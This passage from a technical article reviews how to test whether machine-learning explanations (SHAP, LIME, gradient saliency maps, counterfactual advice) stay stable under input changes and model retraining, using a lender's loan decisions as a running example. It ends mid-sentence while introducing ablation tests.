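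Sengupta and colleagues found that redundancy was a dominant cause of failure for SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Their ranking of explainers is weaker evidence, because the best performer has zero change by construction and the results include a negative value for a quantity defined as a distance. Their index, 1 / (1 + average change), also gives a constant explanation a perfect score.

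### Defining similar inputs by the model's output

A stability test that requires only the same label can compare a refusal at 51% probability with one at 99%, and the reasons for the two may rightly differ. Tolay therefore also limits the change in probability to 0.05. Kiourti and colleagues go further and argue that two inputs are similar only if the model gives them similar outputs, measured by the logit of the predicted class. They do this to separate the explainer's weaknesses from the classifier's.

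To find such inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for each image. It consists of one network that generates images and another that learns to distinguish them from real ones. An extra penalty steers the generator towards images that keep the original label and have a similar logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small colour image and three minutes for a chest X-ray. Their measure is the average distance between the original explanation and those of the generated images.

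They compared eight explainers on three image datasets, using one well-trained and one badly trained classifier for each. On handwritten digits, for example, the classifiers were 99.1% and 69% accurate. Ordinary sensitivity ranked the explainers differently for the two classifiers. Integrated gradients came last for the well-trained classifier of everyday objects and fourth for the badly trained one. On X-rays, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, fell from third to last. The new measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both classifiers.

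This consistency doesn't prove that the measure is right. The measure compares raw scores, so dividing all of an explainer's scores by 100 would make the explainer look 100 times as stable. If some explainers produce larger scores than others, that alone could keep the explainers' order the same.

The limit on the logit was also loose. Kiourti and colleagues allowed a difference of 5, which can divide the odds of the predicted class by 148. If the other logits stay the same, a probability of 99% can fall to 40%. They chose a high limit to include as many similar images as possible, but a lender would hardly call those two predictions nearly the same.

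A validator usually has one model and needs to know how the explainer behaves on it, so a ranking that holds across models is less useful to them than to a researcher. They can still set a limit, as Tolay does, to compare outputs without training extra networks.

### Tests on medical images, network traffic and tabular data

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explainers on eight networks that classify skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They applied JPEG compression, reduced contrast and speckle noise to every test image. For 100 images per explainer, they also searched for the most damaging change that altered each pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

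They measured the distance between saliency maps pixel by pixel. They also introduced a measure of spatial agreement that blurs the maps slightly before comparing them, so maps that highlight neighbouring pixels count as similar. Identical maps score 1. The table gives their results for one network, ResNet50, on skin lesions. Grad-CAM++ is an explainer that makes coarse heat maps from a network's later layers.

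| Change to the image | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ agreement | Grad-CAM++ distance | SmoothGrad agreement | SmoothGrad distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 90% | 0.94 | 9.3 | 0.77 | 9.5 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.83 | 25.9 | 0.77 | 9.6 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.83 | 25.3 | 0.75 | 9.6 |
| Deliberate search | Labels kept | 0.62 | 50.1 | 0.78 | 9.5 |

Under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ is more stable than SmoothGrad when measured by agreement, but less stable when measured by distance. Agreement matters more for a radiologist looking for a lesion, because a heat map that shifts by a pixel still highlights the same place.

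SmoothGrad's results barely depend on how the image was altered. A likely reason is that SmoothGrad adds random noise on every run, so two explanations of the same unaltered image might differ by about as much. If so, the table mostly shows SmoothGrad's own sampling noise. Repeating the explanation on unaltered images would show whether this is the case.

Accuracy on the original images was 91%, so the accuracy column implies that JPEG compression changed the predicted label of at least 14% of them. The Grad-CAM++ comparison includes those images, although their explanations should perhaps have changed. Reduced contrast is a better test of stability because it hardly affected accuracy.

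Tolay's study of network intrusion follows the five steps more closely. It uses Tree SHAP to explain three types of model that classify traffic as benign or an attack. Tolay took 100 records, made ten noisy copies of each, and kept up to five that had the same label and a probability within 0.05 of the original. Tolay added noise to only nine continuous features, at a scale of 1% of each feature's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values.

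| Model | Top-5 Jaccard similarity (95% interval) | Time to explain 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.885 (0.863–0.907) | 701 seconds |
| Decision tree | 0.866 (0.845–0.886) | 5.6 seconds |
| XGBoost | 0.783 (0.763–0.804) | 1.5 seconds |

Jaccard similarity is one minus the Jaccard distance, so replacing one of five features gives a similarity of 0.667. That was the median for XGBoost, so a typical copy had one different feature in its top five. The full rankings looked much more stable, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96. A validator who reported only the correlation would miss most of the changes that a security analyst would notice.

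The random forest's explanations were more stable than XGBoost's but took 476 times as long to produce, and its predictive performance was slightly lower.

Tolay calculated the intervals by resampling the original records, not the copies. The averages for XGBoost exclude two of the 100 records because they had no acceptable copies. Such records may lie where the model is most erratic, so a validator should list them as untested. Results also varied by type of record. For the decision tree, the total change in the scores, relative to their size, averaged 28% for attacks and 5% for benign traffic.

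Vascotto and colleagues tested three explainers designed for neural networks on eight tabular datasets, leaving out LIME and SHAP because earlier work had found them unstable. For each case, they averaged the Spearman correlation between the original feature ranking and the rankings for about 100 altered copies, with a default pass mark of 0.80. They also predicted each case's stability from its neighbours, and labelled a case "uncertain" if it passed but its prediction fell below 0.80. The label is useful because a case can pass by luck in a region where most explanations are unstable.

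They combined the three explainers in two ways, by merging their rankings or by averaging their scores. The choice had a large effect on how many cases passed both checks:

| Dataset | Merged rankings | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 63.4% | 72.6% |
| Bank marketing | 65.2% | 44.6% |
| White wine | 7.5% | 56.5% |
| Mushroom | 0% | 0% |

The networks classified every mushroom correctly, yet hardly any of the explanations were stable by this standard. Vascotto and colleagues say the pass mark was too high for some datasets and recommend adjusting it to the distribution of results. That is reasonable for finding the least stable cases, but a pass mark that moves with the results can't show whether an explainer is good enough to use.

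They also checked whether explanations are more stable for cases on which three different networks agree. They estimated the probability that a case with agreement has a higher stability value than a case without it, where 0.5 is chance. This probability ranged from 0.39 to 0.83 across the datasets and settings, so a stable explanation was an unreliable sign that other models would make the same prediction.

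### Whether the measures can detect a bad explainer

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating Stability Measures*, tested maximum and average sensitivity on two explainers of known quality. One explained a decision tree's predictions by listing the features on the path to each prediction. The other produced random noise as its explanation, alongside a random prediction.

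| Explainer | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact explanation of a decision tree | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random noise | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had expected a value of 1 for random noise and concluded that both measures are unreliable. Expecting 1 is questionable because neither measure has an upper limit. The observed value is also puzzling, since two independent sets of standard Gaussian noise over $d$ pixels are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, which is 14 for only 100 pixels. They attribute the observed value to the restriction to nearby inputs, but fresh noise differs as much between neighbouring images as between distant ones.

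The software may have divided the distance by the size of the input. If a typical pixel value is 128, this gives $\sqrt{2d}/(128\sqrt d) \approx 0.011$, which matches the result. Whatever the cause, a validator who saw only the 0.011 could easily mistake it for near-perfect stability. The measures did separate the two explainers, but this is clear only when both results are compared. A validator should always run the test on random explanations too, using the same software and settings.

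Even a stability measure that detects random noise may not identify the best explainer. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three explainers on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, for which the correct scores could be calculated. LIME's explanations were the least stable but the most accurate.

### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad is the best-known remedy for unstable gradients. Suppose a lender repeatedly adds random noise with a standard deviation of £2,000 to each applicant's income and savings, then averages the resulting gradients. The first applicant's scores become 0.53 for income and 0.47 for savings, and the second applicant's become 0.47 for income and 0.53 for savings. Without smoothing, the entire attribution moved from one feature to the other between the two applicants.

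*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the scores from SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can change as the input changes. The limit is proportional to the model's steepest slope divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling that standard deviation halves the limit. The limit doesn't grow with the number of features.

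The limit applies to the exact average, which SmoothGrad only estimates. With 50 noisy copies, nearly 30% of runs would rank the first applicant's savings above her income. Using about 1,200 copies would reduce this to 2.5% but require about 1,200 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Smoothing can make an explanation less sensitive to input changes but also less repeatable.

Researchers disagree about whether smoothing makes explanations less faithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that it can sharply reduce faithfulness, and in experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful. But *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* proves that smoothing can improve both faithfulness and stability under certain conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings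 by distinguishing faithfulness at one input from faithfulness averaged over the inputs around it.

For the first applicant, the plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of another £200 of savings but misses the gain of 0.09 from another £2,000. The smoothed gradient wrongly predicts a slight gain from the £200, but its prediction of 0.047 for the £2,000 is closer. The lender should therefore match the amount of noise to the size of change the explanation is meant to describe.

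Combining several explainers is another form of averaging. In the example that Vascotto and colleagues discuss, the combination was about as stable as the average of its members, so it was less stable than the best of them.

### Changing the model

Smoothing the model itself avoids the conflict with faithfulness, because the explanation then describes the model that makes the decisions, but it also changes some decisions. Suppose the lender adopts the rounded version of its rule from the previous section, with $\beta = 10$. An applicant with £39,000 of income and £39,000 of savings scores 1.95 under the original model and is refused, but would score 2.02 under the rounded version and get the loan.

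Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause errors, is a more common way to make the model smoother. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports that it made gradient explanations less sensitive and more faithful, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* also recommends it for improving both. However, it doesn't guarantee a stable explanation for any particular applicant. It also produces a new model, so the lender needs to test accuracy and explanations again.

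### Certified bounds

A certified bound guarantees that no input change below a given size can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* provides one for SHAP. If the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its inputs, then exact SHAP scores for $d$ features change by at most

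$$\lambda = 2\sqrt d\,L$$

times the change in the inputs. If the model meets the condition for most pairs of nearby inputs but not all, the guarantee also covers only most pairs.

Such a bound can also protect a ranking. The gap between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\lambda$ times the input change, so two features with a gap of $g$ can't swap places unless the inputs change by at least

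$$r = \frac{g}{\sqrt2\,\lambda}$$

For the first applicant, the gap is 0.01 and $L$ is 1. With two features, this gives $r = 0.0025$, or £50. The nearest tie is actually £141 away, and she would reach it if, for example, her income fell by £100 and her savings rose by £100. The certificate is correct but conservative, and it weakens as features are added. With twenty features and the same gap, it would cover changes of only £16.

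The lender also has to know $L$, and the guarantee applies only to exact scores. Decision trees have no finite $L$, because their output jumps at each split. A lender that uses XGBoost therefore can't get a certificate from this theorem and has to rely on tests with altered copies.

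## Testing explanations after the model is retrained or replaced

Lenders retrain their models as new repayment records come in, and a new model can refuse the same person for a different reason. Suppose nearly all of a lender's past applicants had savings equal to their income. A model that uses income as the score and one that uses savings give those applicants the same scores, so the lender can't tell from its data which model is better.

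A new applicant earns £20,000 and has £20,000 saved. Both models give her a score of 1, in units of £20,000, and the lender refuses her because approval requires a score of 2, as before. SHAP with a blank background row attributes the whole score to income under the first model and to savings under the second. The lender is using the first model, so it tells her that an income of £40,000 would have been enough. A year later she earns £40,000, but the lender has retrained and now uses the second model. Her savings haven't changed, so her score is still 1 and the lender refuses her again.

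### The Rashomon set

The two models belong to the same Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define the set by accuracy on held-out data. For a family of models $F$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$,

$$R_\epsilon = \{f \in F : \mathrm{Acc}(f) \ge \mathrm{Acc}^* - \epsilon\}$$

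where $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy in the family. If the best model is 86% accurate and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model with at least 85% accuracy belongs. Nobody can list all the neural networks that qualify, so researchers train many and keep the ones that do.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when equally good models rank correlated features in opposite orders, no feature ranking can simultaneously match each model's own scores, stay the same for every model, and put every pair of features in order. The lender's first model ranks income above savings, and the second ranks savings above income. A single ranking for both models either contradicts one of them or leaves the two features tied.

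Explanations can also change for reasons other than correlated features. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that a model can be altered so that its explanations change while its predicted labels, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same. They also found large differences between the explanations of networks that had not been deliberately altered. On the German Credit dataset, networks with similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their five most important features on average.

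### How much attributions change after retraining

Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 10,000 applications, five correlated kinds of income such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 XGBoost models and compared the top reason for each refusal. For 43.2% of the refused applicants, the top reason depended on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, so giving the reason as "income" in refusal letters would have avoided many of the changes.

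By contrast, they found no unstable pairs of features in 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an American lender. Some features were correlated, but one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important, so every model ranked them the same way. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order was reversed in more than two of 20 retrained models. One such pair is a low threshold for calling a dataset unstable. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, the share was only 35%.

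The kind of randomness in training also matters. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, only in dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), or in all three. They used three tabular datasets and two image collections, and compared explanations only when two networks predicted the same class for the same input.

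On the tabular datasets, new starting weights generally gave the lowest top-k overlap, and varying everything at once gave similar results. Changing only the data order or dropout left the explanations more alike. A validator who retrains from the same starting weights each time could therefore underestimate the problem. Counting the networks within the accuracy tolerance wouldn't reveal it either, because varying the starting weights often produced fewer such networks even though they disagreed more in both their predictions and their explanations.

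The differences were smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that longer lists of top features agree more by chance. This is unlikely, because two random top-10% lists share 10% of their entries on average, whether each list has two entries or 307. They also used a different type of network for images, which makes the comparison with the tabular data hard to interpret.

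*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) tests models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies goes by air or by land and sea. Balfaqih and Arief retrained each model 20 times and ranked its 47 features by average absolute SHAP score. The top five features had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for a random forest, but only 0.38 for a small neural network. At 0.38, two or three of the top five features typically changed.

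Across all 47 features, however, logistic regression had the highest rank correlation between retrained models, at 0.917. The two tree ensembles averaged only 0.76 to 0.79 because features that hardly mattered kept changing rank. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average correlations across training seeds of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network, but those figures don't show whether the leading features stayed the same.

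Each retraining in the freight study also used a new split of the data, new background rows and a new sample of shipments to explain. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the explainer or the sample instead of the model. The dual-seed protocol of Hwang and colleagues avoids this problem.

### Replacing one type of model with another

A lender may also replace logistic regression with XGBoost, or the reverse. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP scores only on cases where all five models made the same prediction. The rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

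Explanations of the two models should differ somewhat. A linear model can't represent a rule such as "the smaller of income and savings", because under that rule the effect of extra income depends on savings. It therefore has to divide the credit between income and savings differently from a model that uses the rule, even when both make the same decision.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the experiment used Tree SHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of comparison shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. But it could also have shrunk because LIME's linear fits hid real differences.

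In a further experiment, pairs of XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, and Thackshanaramana concluded that training randomness explained none of the gap. But by default, XGBoost doesn't randomly sample rows or columns, and Caraker and colleagues found that without such sampling it produces identical rankings whatever the seed, so the experiment probably compared identical models. A validator who changes only the seed can easily pass a retraining test for the same reason, so the first step is to check that the retrained models differ.

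### When an applicant acts on advice from an old model

A counterfactual explanation that no longer holds after the model changes directly harms someone who relied on it, while changed attributions matter mainly to people who compare explanations. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes an applicant who makes a tremendous effort to follow the system's advice, which researchers call recourse, and is refused again only because the model has shifted.

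*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) was the first study of how model updates caused by changing data affect recourse advice. It proved a trade-off between how much effort the advice requires and how likely an update is to invalidate it. Counterfactual methods usually look for the smallest change that alters the decision, which leaves applicants just over the approval line, so a small shift in that line can put them back below it.

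Asking the applicant for a larger change doesn't always keep a counterfactual valid after retraining. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) found that retraining a network with a new seed or without one training example invalidated counterfactuals up to 94% of the time. Going further past the boundary is always safer in a linear model, but a deep network has many boundaries, and moving away from one can bring the applicant closer to another. In nearly every case, the size of the change explained only about 5% of the variation in failure rates. The researchers had more success choosing counterfactuals where the network is confident and its output changes slowly.

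### Eight kinds of model change

Developers of counterfactual methods have mostly tested them against model updates they chose themselves, so their published results can't be compared. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods and two baselines against the same updates. They used four tabular datasets: Breast Cancer, Diabetes, Wine Quality and HELOC, which contains applications for home equity credit.

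For each dataset, Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five small neural networks with different starting weights. They then made 25 altered versions of each network in each of eight families, or 200 per network and 1,000 per dataset. Every method produced one counterfactual for each selected case with an unfavourable prediction, up to 250 cases per network. The researchers tested each counterfactual on all 200 altered versions of its network. The methods had not used any of these versions for generation or tuning.

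| Family | How the model changes | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap retraining | Draw the training rows again, with replacement | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Use a different width or depth | 4.69% |
| New initialization | Start training from different random weights | 4.57% |
| Label update | Flip 1%, 5% or 10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Change the optimizer or its settings | 3.10% |
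| Data addition | Add some or all of a reserved pool of rows | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | Remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the training rows | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter change | Shift the weights at random by at most 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% |

These percentages are averages over ordinary test cases from the four datasets, and they greatly understate the risk that advice based on counterfactuals will fail. A new initialization changed fewer than 5% of predictions on average, but on Breast Cancer it invalidated half of the counterfactuals from the baseline method of Wachter and colleagues. Those counterfactuals are close to the decision boundary, whereas most ordinary cases are far from it. If retraining is equally likely to move the boundary in either direction, about half of these counterfactuals will fail.

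### What the robust methods protect against

Two of the six methods provide guarantees. RNCE guarantees that a counterfactual will remain valid under every change to the network's weights up to a fixed size. APΔS gives a statistical guarantee for random changes within a chosen range.

The other four methods rely on different assumptions. ROAR, from *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021), searches for advice that withstands the worst change to a linear model's coefficients. If the real model is a neural network, ROAR uses a LIME fit as the linear model. RBR guards against the worst shift in the data near the decision boundary. RobX requires the current model to give consistently favourable predictions for slightly altered copies of the counterfactual. BetaRCE trains a set of possible future models and searches for a counterfactual that most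 of them are likely to classify favourably.

A single robustness percentage can hide several kinds of failure, so Kostrzewa and Zięba report separate measures:

- Coverage is the share of requests for which the method returns a counterfactual.
- Base validity is the share of those counterfactuals that work on the current model.
- Empirical robustness is how often the valid ones still work on a changed model.
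- End-to-end robustness is the product of these three rates.

ROAR's results on Wine Quality show why the separation matters. The method returned a counterfactual for every request, but only 72.8% were valid on the current model, so more than a quarter would have failed even if the model had stayed the same. On average, 93.1% of the valid counterfactuals remained valid after the model changed. ROAR's end-to-end robustness was therefore 1 × 0.728 × 0.931, or 67.8%.

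The table gives results averaged over all eight families. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of the feature's typical deviation from its median.

| Method | HELOC: empirical robustness | HELOC: end-to-end | HELOC: distance | Breast Cancer: end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter (baseline) | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.435 | 67.8% |
| Nearest neighbour (baseline) | 83.1% | 83.1% | 0.858 | 94.8% |
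| RBR | 66.8% | 65.2% | 0.487 | 77.1% |
| ROAR with LIME | 92.7% | 86.2% | 0.477 | 94.6% |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 93.8% | 0.363 | 53.1% |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 97.7% | 0.920 | 97.0% |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.948 | 98.5% |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.367 | 100.0% |

On HELOC, APΔS's counterfactuals required the smallest changes, and nearly 94% of requests led to advice that survived. On Breast Cancer, it did worse than either baseline: 94% of its counterfactuals survived bounded parameter changes, but only 16% survived a new architecture and 11% a new initialization. The last figure is much worse than a coin toss, which suggests that many of the counterfactuals depended on quirks of one network that the others didn't share.

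These failures don't contradict the certificate, because it covers only small changes to the weights of the same network. Widening it to cover ordinary retraining doesn't seem practical, since two networks can make almost the same predictions with completely different weights. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how far the weights of independently trained networks differed on two datasets. When they set APΔS to allow for differences that large, it found no counterfactual for any of the 30 requests they tried.

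RNCE also certifies only small changes to the weights, yet its counterfactuals survived at least 95% of the time in every family on every dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that the certificate doesn't explain this result and that another way of retraining could give worse results. A lender should therefore report the test result and the certificate separately.

The most robust method always required the largest changes, but larger changes improved robustness only when the method chose a good end point. On HELOC, the balanced version of RobX required about 2.6 times as much change as APΔS. The strict version required 43% more than the balanced one, with no measurable gain. The nearest-neighbour baseline, which suggests copying the closest suitable case in the training data, required almost as much change as BetaRCE but was 15 points less robust.

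The benchmark doesn't show whether people could carry out the advice, and it allows changes to fixed features such as age. It covers only numerical features and neural networks. All the added training rows came from the same population as the original ones, so none of the eight families represents a recession or a new type of customer.

Newer methods let the user set the level of protection. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets a minimum average probability of approval across an ensemble of models, and the user can raise that minimum without retraining. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) gives a guarantee for a stated size of model change. A lender considering either method would still need to know whether its own model updates stay within that method's limits.

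### A retraining test for a lender

1. List the updates that could happen before an applicant reapplies, such as new data, new training settings or a new type of model.
2. Build at least 25 variants for each kind of update, and keep them separate from any models used to generate or tune the explanations.
3. Record how many predictions each variant changes and by how much the predicted probabilities move.
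4. For advice, generate the counterfactuals once on the current model and test them on every variant.
5. For attributions, explain each variant with the same explainer seed and background rows, and compare only the cases that get the same decision.
6. Report each kind of update separately, along with the worst variant.

If the lender retrains every month and applicants usually wait a year, the variants should include a model updated twelve times in a row. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on synthetic data, adding a little noise each time. The rank correlation with the original explanation fell to 0.65 by the tenth round and 0.18 by the thirty-first. Real updates may change the model less than this, but testing one update can't show how much twelve will change it.

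Testing with old models is even better than testing with simulated variants. A lender that has kept last year's model can generate advice from it and check how much of that advice works under the current model. This test reflects the actual changes in the population and in the lender's methods, although it covers only one update.

The lender should leave out variants that would fail its own accuracy checks. Kostrzewa and Zięba kept every variant, which is reasonable for comparing methods, but some of those variants may be models that nobody would deploy.

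The worst variant matters because one update affects every applicant. If an average of 98% of counterfactuals survive across 25 variants, each variant may invalidate 2% of them, or one variant may invalidate half and the others none. Testing more applicants can't distinguish these cases, so the lender has to look at the results for each variant. Even if every counterfactual survives all 25 variants, up to 11% of such updates could still invalidate some counterfactuals (95% upper confidence bound).

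### Reasons can change while a promise still holds

An attribution should change when the model starts using different features. An explainer that gave the same reason for the income model and the savings model would be wrong about one of them. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) criticizes evaluation measures that compare every explanation with one fixed answer, because they reward identical explanations for models that weigh the features differently. Tests that randomize a model's weights also assume that explanations should change with the model.

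The lender should therefore store the model that made the decision and explain that model in the notice of reasons, even after replacing it. If the retraining test shows that many applicants would get different reasons from an equally good model, the lender's choice of model was partly arbitrary, but the original letters can still be accurate.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over many retrained models. For the applicant with equal income and savings, averaging the two models' explanations gives each feature half the attribution. This fairly summarizes what the lender's data support, and an engineer choosing features might prefer it. It would be misleading in a refusal letter, because the model used to refuse her relied on only one of the two features.

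The average of the two models' SHAP values becomes accurate if the lender makes its decisions by averaging the models' scores. The combined model's SHAP values then equal that average, provided the background rows are the same. Combining models can also make decisions more consistent. Black and colleagues had ten networks vote and withheld a prediction when the vote was too close. On seven datasets, these ensembles never gave conflicting predictions for the same case, and they usually withheld only 1 to 5% of predictions. Simple ensembling also doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures, on average.

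Counterfactual advice describes what the old model would have approved and implies that the next model will approve it too. The first model would have approved the applicant with an income of £40,000, but the lender's new model would not. Advice to raise both income and savings to £40,000 would have worked under either model, but the applicant would have had to do twice as much.

The lender could instead promise to approve anyone who meets the original terms by a certain date. The applicant then doesn't have to do extra work to protect herself against the lender's updates. This promise can be risky, since the lender may have retrained because people approved under the old model were failing to repay. An earlier deadline reduces that risk but gives applicants less time to act.

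Advice can also fail without any change to the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and Fabris, 2025) studies settings where applicants compete for limited places. If a lender has money for only 100 loans and 300 people follow its advice, at least 200 of them won't get a loan. Testing model variants can't detect this, so the lender also has to estimate how many people will act on the advice.

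*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) argues that recourse should be a policy goal in its own right where it is desirable, and suggests periodic audits to check that people still have it. A lender could run such an audit before each update by testing on the new model all the advice that applicants may still be following. It could then warn the people affected while they still have time to change their plans, or delay the update if too much of the advice would fail.

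## Checking that a stable explanation reflects the model

The explainer that ranks the day of the week first for every applicant passes every stability test, so catching it takes a different kind of test. One way is to erase everything the model learned and run the explainer again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

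Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down to the input or one layer at a time, and compares the explanations before and after. The label test trains a second network on the same data with the labels shuffled. That network can fit the shuffled labels only by memorizing them. In the paper's experiments, it got over 95% of its training examples right but did no better than guessing on new ones. If its explanations match the original network's, the explanations can't depend on the relationship between the inputs and the true labels.

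On image classifiers, gradients passed the tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. In the weight test, both guided methods produced the same maps however many layers were random. Guided backpropagation's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions and uses no trained model. Because objects have edges, a map of edges can easily be mistaken for an explanation of why a network recognized a bird.

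With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird remained visible after many layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the signs were included, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input (or by its distance from a baseline), so a pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero regardless of the weights. Similarly, if a loan applicant had no debts, her debt would get a score of zero from both a trained model and a random one, so the two explanations would partly agree for a reason unrelated to either model. A validator should therefore keep the signs and leave out features that would score zero whatever the weights are.

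SHAP and LIME calculate their scores from the model's outputs, so they should normally pass. The weight test can still catch a mistake in how a lender installed them. For example, if the explanation service is loading last year's model, randomizing the current one won't change the letters. A tree ensemble has no weights to randomize, but the label test works for any type of model.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explainer should meet. Random scores also pass it because they change every time, although the rerun test would catch them. An explainer that computes SHAP scores correctly and then reverses the ranking would pass both tests.

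### Objections to the weight test

An explainer can also fail the weight test when its explanations are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit on a blank background. A random network may still respond to the strokes and ignore the background, so correct explanations of the random and trained networks would both highlight the digit.

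They therefore designed tasks where the two explanations should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to the picture and trained one network to identify the shape and a second to identify the digit. In a third, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and its maps for the trained networks highlighted the relevant object.

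This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the model to some extent. But the evidence comes from example maps, and the networks differed greatly. An engineer looking for a subtle flaw needs an explainer that also responds to small differences. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, even when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between saliency methods.

Results also vary with the type of network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023), four explainers did equally well on the detector EfficientDet-D0, while guided backpropagation did badly on another detector, Faster R-CNN. The scores are rough because they came from visual judgements of 15 detections. Part of the pattern arises because guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only where the network has ReLU units. EfficientDet-D0 has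 none, so a published pass for guided backpropagation on that detector is a pass for the plain gradient.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank explainers. The usual measure of similarity between maps, the structural similarity index, depends partly on their covariance. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance close to zero, so their similarity is also close to zero. Because the test treats low similarity as a good result, noisier explainers seem to do better.

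They also argue that a faithful explanation should partly survive the randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the upper layers can make the network respond to it. Strong signals also tend to persist. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another of the same size, and new random weights connect both to the next layer. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 6% of the time. In one network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomizing a layer left many of the outputs strongly correlated with their original values.

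This may explain why the weight test disagreed with a test based on the network's output. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how much the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did better than gradients and integrated gradients on this test, but worse on the weight test. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomization changes the explanation at all.

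*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to fix the measurement in the randomization test. The first averages over noisy samples to reduce the advantage of noisy explainers. The second measures how much more complex the explanation becomes after randomization, instead of comparing maps. Neither version can show that the highest-scored features are the ones the model uses.

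### Removing the most important features

Ablation tests check the ranking by altering the features that the explanation puts at the top and watching the prediction. Let $x'$ be a copy of the input with its top $k$ features altered, and $x''$ a copy with all the other features altered. The prediction gaps on important and unimportant features are

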